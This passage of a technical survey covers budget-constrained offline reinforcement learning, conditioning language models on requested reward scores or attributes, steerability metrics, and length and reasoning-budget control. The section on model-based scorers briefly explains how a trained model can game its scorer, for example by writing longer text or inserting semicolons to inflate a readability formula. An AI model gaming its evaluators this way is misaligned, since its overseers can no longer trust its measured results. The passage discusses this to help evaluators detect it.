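Brahmanage and Kumar drop the reward target, so it can't conflict with the cost budget. The user enters only the budget, and the agent maximizes reward among the actions that the budget allows. The method first learns from the log, ignoring rewards, the lowest expected future cost possible after each action, called Q. An action is allowed if its Q is no higher than the remaining budget. For example, if the courier agent has a budget of 2 red lights, it can't take an order across town that leads to at least 3 on average even with the most careful riding.

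If nothing depends on chance, the code can track the budget by subtracting each cost as it occurs. Chance makes this harder. Suppose an order leads with equal probability to a quiet road, where the agent can finish the shift without running a red light, or to a busy road, where it will run at least 3. Q for the order is then 1.5, which is within a budget of 2. But if the agent ends up on the busy road with that budget, every action has a Q above 2.

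Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget differently. Without discounting, their rule is

new budget = lowest expected cost from the new situation + (old budget − Q)

The unused part of the budget is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Adding it to each road's lowest expected cost gives a new budget of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 on the quiet road and 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 on the busy road. These average 2, as the user requested, and the agent always has an action that fits its budget. They prove that an agent that takes only such actions has an expected cost within the original limit, provided that the limit is no lower than the lowest expected cost from the start. The rule can't protect a single run, because on the busy road it allows the agent 3.5 red lights although the user set a limit of 2.

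The proof assumes exact values of Q, while a real agent has only estimates. If they are too low, the agent will treat actions that exceed its budget as if they were within it. During training, every recorded step gets a random budget at least as large as the estimated Q of its action. For a budget of 2, the agent therefore sees only examples with an estimated Q of 2 or less. Brahmanage and Kumar found that this was enough in practice and added no further penalty. The same approach can handle several kinds of cost with a separate budget for each.

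In a grid world small enough to calculate the best possible policy, the method stayed within the limit and received slightly less reward than the optimum when movement was noisy. On the benchmark, its average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, but this caution lowered its reward on some of them. In SafetyGym, its average reward was 0.38, against 0.54 for CDT, which had an average cost ratio of 1.06. On the driving tasks, it got more reward than CDT (0.69 against 0.42) at about the same cost.

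They also trained agents on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. An agent received a reward for reaching its destination and a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In the most crowded fifth of the scenarios, the rate of such encounters was 30% for the human captains and 26% for the agent, which reached its destination in 88% of runs. One competing method reduced the rate to 11% but never reached the destination. The other ships followed their recorded paths and didn't react to the agent. The test compares methods with one another and with human captains, so it doesn't show how closely the agent would keep to a requested limit.

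### What a benchmark average says about one agent

Most of these results are averages over three limits and several training runs, and often over many tasks. They are useful for deciding which method to try first, but they don't show whether the one trained network someone deploys will stay within a particular limit on a particular task.

RCDT's cost ratio averaged 0.95 across the 17 SafetyGym tasks, but four of them had ratios between 1.62 and 2.46. Low ratios on other tasks, such as 0.01 on Walker2d, brought the average down. A company whose task resembles one of those four should expect a violation.

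Averaging over limits and training runs also hides violations. For Ant-Run, CDT's ratios were 0.90 at a limit of 20 and 1.10 at a limit of 40, which average to 1. On the PointButton1 task, Brahmanage and Kumar report an average ratio of 0.79 for their method with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some of the averaged results were far over the limit.

Retraining a method can also change whether it stays within the limit. Bai and colleagues tested CDT on the same benchmark as Brahmanage and Kumar, and 26 tasks appear in both papers' main results. On four of these, CDT was within the limit in one paper and over it in the other. On BallRun, a task with a rolling robot, its cost ratio was 0.62 in Bai and colleagues' paper and 1.16 in Brahmanage and Kumar's. A published cost ratio may not apply to a newly trained copy of the method, so users should measure their own agent's cost at the limit it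 will have to meet.

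## Asking a language model for a reward score or an attribute level

A robot simulator calculates reward and cost as the robot moves, but text has no built-in score, so anyone who requests a certain quality from a language model needs a way to score its output. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons of answers and gives each new answer a single number. For an attribute such as formality, a formula or a human rater can also provide the score.

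### Training with the score in the prompt

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, applied hindsight labels to whole answers. Their method, conditional alignment, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example answers.
2. Train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared.
3. Score about 100,000 answers with the reward model, and rescale the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
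4. Insert each score between the question and the answer, and train the language model to predict the answer from both.

The user then enters the score they want in the same place. In their evaluation, Hu and colleagues always requested 5.0, although most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. Human raters found the answers about as helpful as those from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that needed 730 GPU hours, compared with 65 for their method. The paper shows answers to other requested scores for only one question, about time management. At 5.0 the model gave useful tips, at 0.0 it replied with a short question, and at −5.0 it wrote a garbled programming task. The higher request clearly helped, but Hu and colleagues don't report the reward model's scores for these answers, so we can't tell whether the answer requested at 5.0 scored close to 5 or only 2.

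SteerLM replaces the single score with several attributes. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model trained on these and some older ratings then labeled another dataset, and Llama 2 70B learned to write each answer from the question and the answer's labels. With all five attributes set to 4, it scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of test questions graded by GPT-4. The same model trained without labels scored 6.29.

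Wang and colleagues also varied the complexity and verbosity settings. Raising the complexity setting moved the reading level of the answers from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1, and raising the verbosity setting moved their average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Both changes were in the right direction, but grades and characters can't be compared with a request on a scale from 0 to 4. The rise of 0.6 grades also looks small, since the complexity scale in the rating guidelines runs from language children can understand to the language of experts.

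Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, put two or three reward scores in the prompt. They plotted obtained scores against desired scores, one reward at a time, and described the two as "positively correlated", but they reported no tracking error.

### Which scores to request when goals conflict

A very helpful answer to a dangerous question is usually not a harmless one, so a request for the highest score on both may be infeasible. Users of Rewards-in-Context therefore enter weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and a rule turns the weights into scores to request. With N rewards, a weight w, and the lowest and highest training scores min and max, the rule is:

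- request = max, if w is at least 1/N
- request = min + N · w · (max − min), if w is below 1/N

Suppose both scores run from −3 to 3. The rule then sets the requested helpfulness to 3 and the requested harmlessness to −3 + 2 × 0.2 × 6 = −0.6. A simpler rule would map each weight linearly onto the score range, giving 1.8 and −1.8, both lower. With equal weights, the simpler rule would give 0 and 0, the midpoint of each range, while the Rewards-in-Context rule gives 3 and 3. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the simpler rule led to worse combinations of scores.

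Few answers in their data scored near the top on both rewards, so they generated 20,000 more by asking the model for score combinations near the best ones. They scored these answers, removed every answer that fell below a threshold on all the rewards, and trained on the rest.

The rule comes from an optimization problem that includes, for each reward, a curve relating the requested score to the achieved score. Yang and colleagues assumed that this curve is a straight line from the lowest score to the highest. Their main results show which combinations of average scores each method can reach, and Rewards-in-Context reached better combinations than two competing methods. A user who wants a harmlessness score of exactly −0.6 can't tell from these results how close the model will come.

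Training on low-scoring answers also has a risk. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores, and that this applies to all conditional training. (For image models, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, condition on a win, tie or loss for each quality, so there is no numeric level to match.)

### Tests that compared the request with the result

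*You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) compared requested with achieved emotion on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). For valence, the correlation was 0.94, but the slope, which the paper calls gain, was only 0.26. The gain for arousal was 0.13. A user who asks for a much sadder text therefore gets a slightly sadder one. Learned control tokens, which are inputs trained to carry the request, did no better, with a valence gain of at most 0.21.

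The models in this test learned from preferences among answers that they had sampled themselves. If none of the sampled answers is very sad, the model can't learn to write one from those preferences. The gain was larger when the most extreme samples were more extreme, so this is a coverage problem similar to that of an agent whose log contains only medium returns.

*Persona Dosing* (2026) reports much closer matches. Its method changes a model's internal activations to strengthen a personality trait, and uses calibration tests to choose the strength of the change for a given target. On new questions, the mean absolute error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, for targets such as 60. This excludes targets that calibration had found unreachable. Of 28 requests, 22 were reachable with a Llama model, 20 with Qwen and 14 with Gemma. Gemma had the smallest error, but that figure excludes half of the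 requests. The errors are also for averages over many questions, so a single answer can be further from the target.

### Too little change and unrequested change

A model can also reach the requested level of one attribute and change others that the user wanted to keep. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured both kinds of error in a rewriting task. They scored every text on four scales, using formulas instead of a model:

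- Reading difficulty, from the length of sentences and words
- Formality, from the mix of parts of speech
- Variety of vocabulary
- Length in words

Each scale runs from 0 to 1 and covers the middle 95% of 8,303 news articles, novels, social media posts and television synopses. For reading difficulty, 0 means US school grade 2.8 and 1 means grade 12.9.

A text is then a point with four coordinates. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the text the user wants, and ẑ the text the model writes. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

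steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

This miss has a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. With u as an arrow of length 1 pointing from z₀ to z*:

miscalibration = |(z* − ẑ) · u| / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖(z* − ẑ) − [(z* − ẑ) · u] u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the share of the model's total change that is perpendicular to the requested change. Suppose a user wants to raise a text's difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7, roughly from sixth grade to tenth, and keep its formality at 0.4. The model raises the difficulty only to 0.5 and also raises the formality to 0.55.

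- Steering error: √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25
- Miscalibration: 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5
- Orthogonality: 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6

Chang and colleagues call the sideways change a side effect, but when a request covers several attributes, the sideways change also includes changing those attributes in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for 0.3 more difficulty and 0.3 more formality and gets 0.4 and 0.2, with no change in other attributes, the miscalibration is 0 but the orthogonality is 0.32.

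The main test used 2,048 requests, each for a change in three of the four attributes. The models included GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so the results don't cover more recent models. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better at matching the requested size of change. Within Llama 3.1, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8B model to 0.455 for the 70B model. But orthogonality stayed high, and the lowest value, for Llama-3.3-70B, was 0.718. At that value, a text moves slightly further perpendicular to the requested direction than along it.

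This is partly because some attributes usually go together. When the user asked only for text that was harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions.

More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left orthogonality high, even when they told the model to change nothing else. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four samples, the small Llama-3.1-8B had a steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one sample. The model can therefore produce better rewrites but rarely does on the first attempt. Further gains require many more samples, since each doubling lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

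Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. To keep the task simple, they measured only difficulty and formality and requested a change in one of them at a time. These are the averages on 1,024 requests with new texts:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
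| Before training, best of 128 samples | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Penalty for miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Penalty for orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Penalty for the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Copying the original text unchanged gives a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects. The untrained model did this in 13% of cases, and its average miscalibration was almost as high, at 0.986. After training with the full penalty, the model never copied the text, and its average error fell from 99% to 29% of the requested change.

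The training did not reduce side effects. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, and because the model now changes the text more, the same share means a larger unrequested change. Penalizing only one kind of error made the other worse. Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes, which the model had not seen in training. When the attributes had to move in opposite directions, orthogonality fell slightly after training, from 0.330 to 0.317. When they had to move in the same direction, it rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap between the two as a sign that the model controls the attributes more independently, but the gap closed mostly because the results for same-direction requests got worse.

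### Numbers and words for intensity

The prompts in this study used "slightly" for small changes, "much" for large ones, and no modifier for changes in between. The model had no information about what size each word stood for, so some miscalibration was unavoidable. The scoring allowed for this by sorting changes into the same size categories. A number also needs a scale familiar to the model, though it seems more precise than a word. *SAC* (2025) supplies a scale for personality traits, with a rubric that uses five ratings, such as how often a trait shows, to define each level from 1 to 5.

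*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* compared plain numbers from 1 to 7 with a dial that acts on the choice of each word. At every step, the dial's software calculates the probability of each possible next token x twice, with and without the attribute in the prompt, and scales the difference:

log p(x) = log p(x without attribute) + λ · [log p(x with attribute) − log p(x without attribute)]

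For example, if the instruction "be formal" doubles the probability of the word "regards", then λ = 2 makes the word four times as likely as it would be without the instruction, and λ = 0 removes the instruction's effect. The software then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Adjusting λ requires no training, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

The test used Qwen3-8B, 35 style attributes, and GPT-5.4 as the judge of intensity. These are the slopes of judged against requested intensity:

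| Attributes set at once | Number in the prompt | Dial |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| All tests | 0.31 | 0.58 |

At a slope of 0.31, moving the request from 1 to 7 raises the judged intensity by less than 2 points. The dial roughly doubled that increase, but its effect varied by attribute. It raised the slope from 0.10 to 0.99 for "tense", but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.10 for "friendly" and from 0.31 to −0.08 for "generous".

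A slope also doesn't show whether each step has the same effect. In the test, level 4 stood for λ = 0, level 5 for about 3.3 and level 7 for 10. The effect stopped growing at about 3.3, so levels 5, 6 and 7 probably produced similar texts. The finished slider runs only from 0 to 3, and the paper gives no slope for that range.

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* tested ten words from "slightly" to "drastically" in 6,620 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to set the percentage of time that architects spend on innovation, after an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation." With no current value in the prompt and the least random sampling setting, the ten words produced only five different median values:

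- "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%.
- "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly".
- The five stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70%.

Fifty percent may be the model's default for any increase. The test can't rule this out because every instruction included an intensity word. When the prompt gave a current value of 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to settings about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. At a current value of 50%, the difference was 5 points, and at 75%, all ten words led to a setting of 80%.

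The test had no human comparison group, and people may not distinguish "somewhat" from "mildly" either. But when the prompt asked for an exact percentage, the model reproduced it every time. The model only has to copy the number into a setting here, so a user who knows the value they want is better off entering it. A formality of 2 out of 7 is harder because the model has to produce it through word choice.

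### When the scorer is itself a model

In most of this work, a model also measures the achieved level, so an answer can get the requested score without having the quality that the score is meant to measure. For example, if a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the answers with high labels will tend to be long. A model trained on those labels can then meet a request for a high score by writing more, and the same reward model will score the result highly.

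The same score can also mean different things for different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) examined a reward model for helpfulness by scoring 100 answers to each of 10 prompts and comparing the scores with their ranks. For most prompts the scores didn't match the ranks, and the mismatch varied from prompt to prompt. An answer scoring 1.0 might beat 90 of the 100 answers to one prompt but only 40 of those to another. With conditional alignment, requesting 1.0 would mean requesting an excellent answer to the first prompt and a below-average answer to the second. Labeling each answer with its rank among several answers to the same prompt would avoid this, but it requires generating and scoring those extra answers.

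How a judge uses the rating scale also affects the measured slope. Suppose a model's texts really become 0.6 points more formal for each point requested, but the judge avoids extreme ratings and registers only half of any difference. The measured slope is then 0.3. Two methods scored by the same judge can still be compared, but the slope of 0.31 for numbers in a prompt may understate how well the model responds. *From Words to Widgets* checked another judge, GPT-5-mini, against human ratings of 126 texts and found moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa doesn't show whether a judge compresses the scale. To find out, an evaluator can have people rate some texts from each requested level and calculate the slope from their ratings.

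Chang and colleagues used formulas to score texts so that scoring errors wouldn't be mistaken for the model's errors. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B which of two texts was more formal or harder to read, it agreed with the formulas about 73% of the time. It agreed 67% of the time on variety of vocabulary and 84% of the time on length, which is a simple count.

But formulas can also reward the wrong change. The one for reading difficulty is

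grade = 0.39 · (words per sentence) + 11.8 · (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores at grade 6.8. Replacing every second full stop with a semicolon doubles the sentence length and raises the score to grade 12.6 without changing a word. A model trained to match this score could learn such tricks. Because the score comes from a formula, an evaluator can work out which tricks it would reward and look for them in the output.

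When a model does the scoring, the evaluator has to test it to find its weaknesses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers measure the calibration of such scorers on fixed benchmarks, if at all, and that these benchmarks poorly predict how well training with the scorer will work. Its own scorer chooses between listed options and outputs a probability for each. The method averages over different orders of the options, because a judge may prefer whichever comes first, and then adjusts two parameters on a small set of examples with known answers. The paper also compares the trained model with one trained on random rewards, since some Qwen models improve even with those. To check whether a model meets a requested score, the evaluator can similarly measure its outputs with a second scorer that was not used in training. If the outputs closely match the requested scores according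 to the first scorer but hardly at all according to the second, the model has probably learned the first scorer's quirks.

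## Asking a language model for a set length or reasoning budget

Length is the easiest outcome to check because a program can count the words or tokens in an answer exactly, without the errors a reward model or judge would add. The evaluator only has to choose the unit, since models split text into tokens differently, and decide whether to count hidden reasoning. Counting it can change the result a lot. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) found that GPT-5.4's visible answers to a set of yes/no questions averaged about 56 tokens, while the bill implied about 198. Instructions to write tersely shortened only the visible part, so the cost barely changed.

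Models often miss a requested length by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues tested six closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens. When the prompt asked for an exact length, the average deviation was between 66% and 135%. Most of the responses that missed were too long. The models' length scores were above 98 out of 100 when the prompt set a minimum length, but only 52 to 78 when it set a maximum.

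One reason is that a model reads text as tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, and *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this splitting hides the units a user wants counted. Another reason is that nothing in the text so far shows its length, so the model has to estimate it, whereas a writer can check the word count in a text editor.

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 1,000 summaries, then asked each model how long its own summaries were. The errors were larger for longer summaries. Llama-3.1-8B was better at counting words than tokens, and it also followed word targets more closely. For targets between 100 and 400, it missed word targets by 33 words on average and token targets by 109 tokens. Qwen3-8B did slightly better with tokens, so both units are worth testing.

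### A budget written in the prompt

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a user may want to limit that reasoning to save time or money. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning under a given number of tokens while solving grade-school math problems.

| Requested limit | Qwen3-8B: mean tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: mean tokens used |
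|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

The slope is 0.36 for the smaller model and 0.21 for the larger one, so requesting 100 more tokens adds only 36 or 21 tokens to the reasoning. A single slope describes Qwen3-8B poorly, because its slope falls from 0.91 between the first two requests to 0.13 between the last two.

Verma explains this as a tendency to use the length each problem needs. If a problem takes about 500 tokens to solve and check, the model can finish without using all of a 1,024-token limit, but a 256-token limit would make it stop before it has an answer. The accuracy results are consistent with this explanation, since higher limits brought no gain. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 92% for Qwen3-8B and between 94% and 97% for the larger model. The models might use more of a large budget on harder problems.

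The request was an upper limit, so using 735 of 1,024 tokens is not an error. Qwen3-8B exceeded a limit of 256 tokens on 82.5% of problems and a limit of 1,024 on 15.7%. A user who needs an average of 256 could try requesting fewer, as with the recalibrated cost limits. Extending the line from the first two results suggests requesting about 60 tokens, but nobody has tested whether the line continues that far down.

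Very short length limits can be easier to obey if the question needs only a short answer. Adeyemi and colleagues told eight models that their entire response must be 15 tokens or fewer. The responses averaged 9.9 tokens, but most of the questions needed only a letter or a yes or no. On the mathematics problems, where the working matters, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 38.5%. Software stopped every response at 20 tokens, and Adeyemi and colleagues don't report how many fell between 16 and 20.

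The same paper reports that 99% of outputs exceeded 15 tokens in another part of the experiment, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model violated a length request. The researchers had shortened the questions to 15 tokens, and the printed prompt asks for an accurate and complete answer without mentioning length. The outputs averaged 19.8 tokens because the software stopped them at 20, so their length without that cutoff is unknown.

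### Putting the count into the text

If models miss because they can't see the count, showing it to them should help. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, have the model write the count itself. Their prompt tells it to put a number before each word, counting down from the target:

(5) The (4) parcel (3) arrived (2) before (1) noon. (0)

At every point, the last number shows how many words remain. The model only has to continue a simple pattern and stop at zero, and a program then deletes the numbers. These are the shares of English texts with exactly the requested number of words, for targets from 1 to 1,000:

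| Model | Plain request | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

The exception is o4-mini, a reasoning model that was already good at counting. Its exact matches became more common, but its average deviation rose from 4% to 48%. It sometimes refused the task or stopped after a few markers, perhaps because the countdown resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

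The countdown also makes the writing worse in some tasks. On a set of varied questions, GPT-4.1's quality score fell by almost one point to 4.06. When the model first wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown, the score rose to 5.33, but only 66.9% of the answers had the exact length. For the countdown alone, the paper gives the match rate on these questions as 96.3% in one place and 74.9% in another. The user also pays for a marker with every word.

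Having a model count down words doesn't necessarily control how many tokens it writes. In the token-based test by Zhang and colleagues, the countdown prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation from 71% to 141%. This is a small, older model, so the result may reflect its difficulty following the countdown as well as the change from words to tokens.

Xiao and colleagues use software to count tokens for the model. Each time the model finishes a sentence, the software pauses it and inserts the total so far into the text. This is similar to the return-to-go loop for agents, except that the model receives the amount used and has to calculate the remainder. Inserting the total only between sentences disrupts the writing less than adding a marker at every word.

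With this feedback, the share of Qwen3-8B's report summaries within 10 tokens of the target rose from 15% to 58%, and the share with exactly the requested number of sentences rose from 36% to 79%. The judged quality of the token-limited summaries fell slightly, from 4.96 to 4.84. The smaller Qwen3-4B also came within 10 tokens more often (21%, up from 12%), but its average error rose from 58 to 61 tokens, so some of its misses must have become larger. On general questions, the models sometimes filled the space without regard to quality. Xiao and colleagues addressed this with further training on examples that included the feedback.

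### Predicting how much text is still to come

A count shows how much the model has written, but not how much it still has to say. Zhang and colleagues train a second model to predict that. For every position in a large set of finished answers, the number of remaining tokens is known, so the training needs no human labels. The target is

value = −(1 − γ^k)

where k is the number of tokens remaining and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.63 when 100 tokens remain and −0.10 when 10 remain. The formula is the discounted return of an agent that pays a small penalty for every token. It keeps all targets between −1 and 0, although real answers range from a few tokens to more than 32,000.

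To produce an exact length, the software repeats three steps:

1. Take the most likely next tokens from the language model.
2. Use the predictor to estimate how much text would follow each of them.
3. Choose the token whose estimate is closest to the number of tokens left.

Suppose 40 tokens are left. If "wait" would probably lead to 90 more tokens and "therefore" to 35, the software chooses "therefore". The Doctor method applies the same rule to returns.

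The predictor reduced the average deviation of Qwen2.5-7B from 71% to 44%. Feedback between segments reached a deviation of 16% but used eight passes per answer. Repeatedly revising the answer reached 14% with eight passes, and adding the predictor lowered the deviation to 6%. The predictor needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also makes writing 1.9 times slower, even when the software skips it at steps where the next token is nearly certain.

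The predictor can also shorten answers without a fixed target, by raising the probability of tokens that lead to shorter answers. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 63% of grade-school problems, using roughly 200 tokens on average. When software cut the model off instead, it solved about 6% at the same average length. The model could therefore already produce shorter solutions, but it rarely did.

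### Training on length targets

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose such solutions when the prompt asks for them. Aggarwal and Welleck did this with L1, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each training problem included a random target length between 100 and 4,000 tokens.

After training, the average length on mathematics problems was within about 3% of the target, and the paper's plots show that most individual answers were also close. On general reasoning and knowledge questions, which the training did not include, the error was 20–40%. It was largest when the prompt asked for long reasoning on questions that needed little, so the model still tended toward the length a problem needed.

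The exact-length version was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without length targets. The upper-limit version closed this gap, often with half as many tokens as the exact-length version, because it could finish easy problems early. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1, a method that controls length by interrupting the reasoning or appending "Wait".

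The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* describes training with both of L1's rewards in turn, first for about 300 steps on exact targets and then for about 100 steps on upper limits. *CODA* (2026) takes no number from the user and allocates reasoning by problem difficulty. This is convenient, but the user has no requested level to check.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a separate controller to keep the reasoning within a budget. Penalizing only overruns would encourage the controller to stop early on unsolved problems, because a wrong answer scores better within the budget than over it. The paper's reward therefore also penalizes a wrong answer that leaves part of the budget unused.

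Many developers also limit length during training without mentioning a number in the prompt. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model can learn this limit permanently. The team trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, stopped every attempt at about 4,000 tokens, and gave no reward for unfinished attempts. On competition problems with the same limit, the trained model was 35 percentage points more accurate than the original. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it was 30 points less accurate, because it still used only about 5,000 tokens on average while the original used 27,000. Making it continue by adding "Wait" did not improve its accuracy at the higher limit.

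A request for long reasoning may therefore fail because of a limit the user doesn't know about. The paper also reports that models without training on stated budgets largely ignore them. Before paying for a larger budget, a user should check whether the model's output gets longer.

A fixed budget can also be too small for the task. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a training penalty on reasoning above 512 tokens roughly halved the reasoning's length but reduced accuracy on pairs of difficult decisions from 61.7% to 52.9%. Without a penalty, about a third of the runs were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens, compared with about a tenth when the penalty began at 3,072 tokens.

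### Obeying a limit and being cut off

An enforced cap guarantees the maximum length because software stops the model at the limit, but the model may not have given an answer by then. When Verma capped Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens with reasoning switched on, every run used all 256 tokens on reasoning and never started an answer. The violation rate was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. With reasoning switched off and a cap of 512 tokens, accuracy was 92%.

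A model may use up even a very large token cap before it starts its answer. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven small open models 32,000 tokens for each programming task. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the runs reached the cap before the model began writing its program. In 94% of all runs that ended this way, the model was repeating itself, so a higher cap would probably have helped few of them.

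A better way to enforce a limit is to stop the reasoning before the budget runs out. The software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, adds a cue such as "Final answer:", and gives the model a few more tokens to respond. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried this with the original Qwen3.5-4B at about 4,000 tokens, where almost every run would otherwise have ended without an answer. Accuracy rose by 56 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, 15 on programming tasks and 9 on competition mathematics. The science questions have four answer options, so guessing would give 25%, and the gain in mathematics is a better indication of how often the unfinished reasoning already contained a solution.

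Twist and colleagues also found that ending the reasoning this way gave more direct control than prompting the model to reason less, which helped only some models.

An evaluator should therefore report the share of runs that the software cut off at the limit separately from the share that finished within it. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish a model that plans its answer to fit the limit from one that gets interrupted.

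### Choosing a budget from right, wrong and unfinished answers

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) builds this distinction into a method for choosing a budget. At any token count, an attempt is correct, wrong or unfinished. In its example, Qwen3-8B had to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave 353, which is wrong, after 3,032 tokens. A third was still calculating when it reached the cap of 4,096.

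For a budget of B tokens, the three probabilities add up to 1:

P(right by B) + P(wrong by B) + P(unfinished at B) = 1

Adding up the probabilities that the model is still writing at each token position, up to the limit, gives the expected number of tokens used, because each position adds a token only if the model is still writing. The following numbers are invented.

| Budget | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Mean tokens used | Tokens per additional right answer |
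|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 5% | 55% | 430 | – |
| 1,000 | 70% | 10% | 20% | 605 | 583 |
| 2,000 | 78% | 14% | 8% | 735 | 1,625 |
| 4,000 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 835 | 5,000 |

Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens uses an average of 130 more tokens per question and adds 8 right answers per 100 questions, so each additional right answer takes 130 / 0.08 = 1,625 tokens. A user willing to spend 2,000 tokens on a right answer should choose the 2,000 budget. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the 4 additional wrong answers per 100 questions reduce the net gain to 8 − 4 = 4. Each answer gained then takes 3,250 tokens, and the user should stay at 1,000.

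Looking only at the accuracy of finished answers would be misleading, because it falls from 89% at 500 tokens to 82% at 4,000 even though the number of right answers doubles. With the smaller budget, the model finishes mostly easy questions, while the larger budget lets it finish harder ones too.

The user can do a single set of runs with a high cap, record when each answer finished, and fill in the rows for all lower caps. This works only if the model writes the same text whatever the cap is. If the prompt states the budget, or the software forces an answer at the end, the user has to run the model separately at each budget.

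Jiang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to answers from ten language models, so that it can predict the three probabilities for a new question from its text. On 1,387 mathematics questions with a cap of 4,096 tokens, the models failed in different ways:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Mean tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 578 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 1,229 |
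| Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 595 |

A higher cap could add at most 0.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, because nearly all its failures are wrong answers. For Qwen3.5-9B it could add up to 9.7 points.

They then used the predictions to choose a model and a budget for each question. The choice maximizes

P(right by B) − η · price per token · expected tokens used

where η sets how much weight the user gives to cost. Compared with always using Gemma4-31B at the full cap, this cut the average cost by 53%, while the share of right answers fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. The prices were hypothetical, and for most questions the method kept the full cap of 4,096 tokens. Much of the saving therefore probably came from sending questions to cheaper models, and the experiment doesn't show how much a well-chosen budget saves by itself.

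## Giving a language-model agent a spending limit

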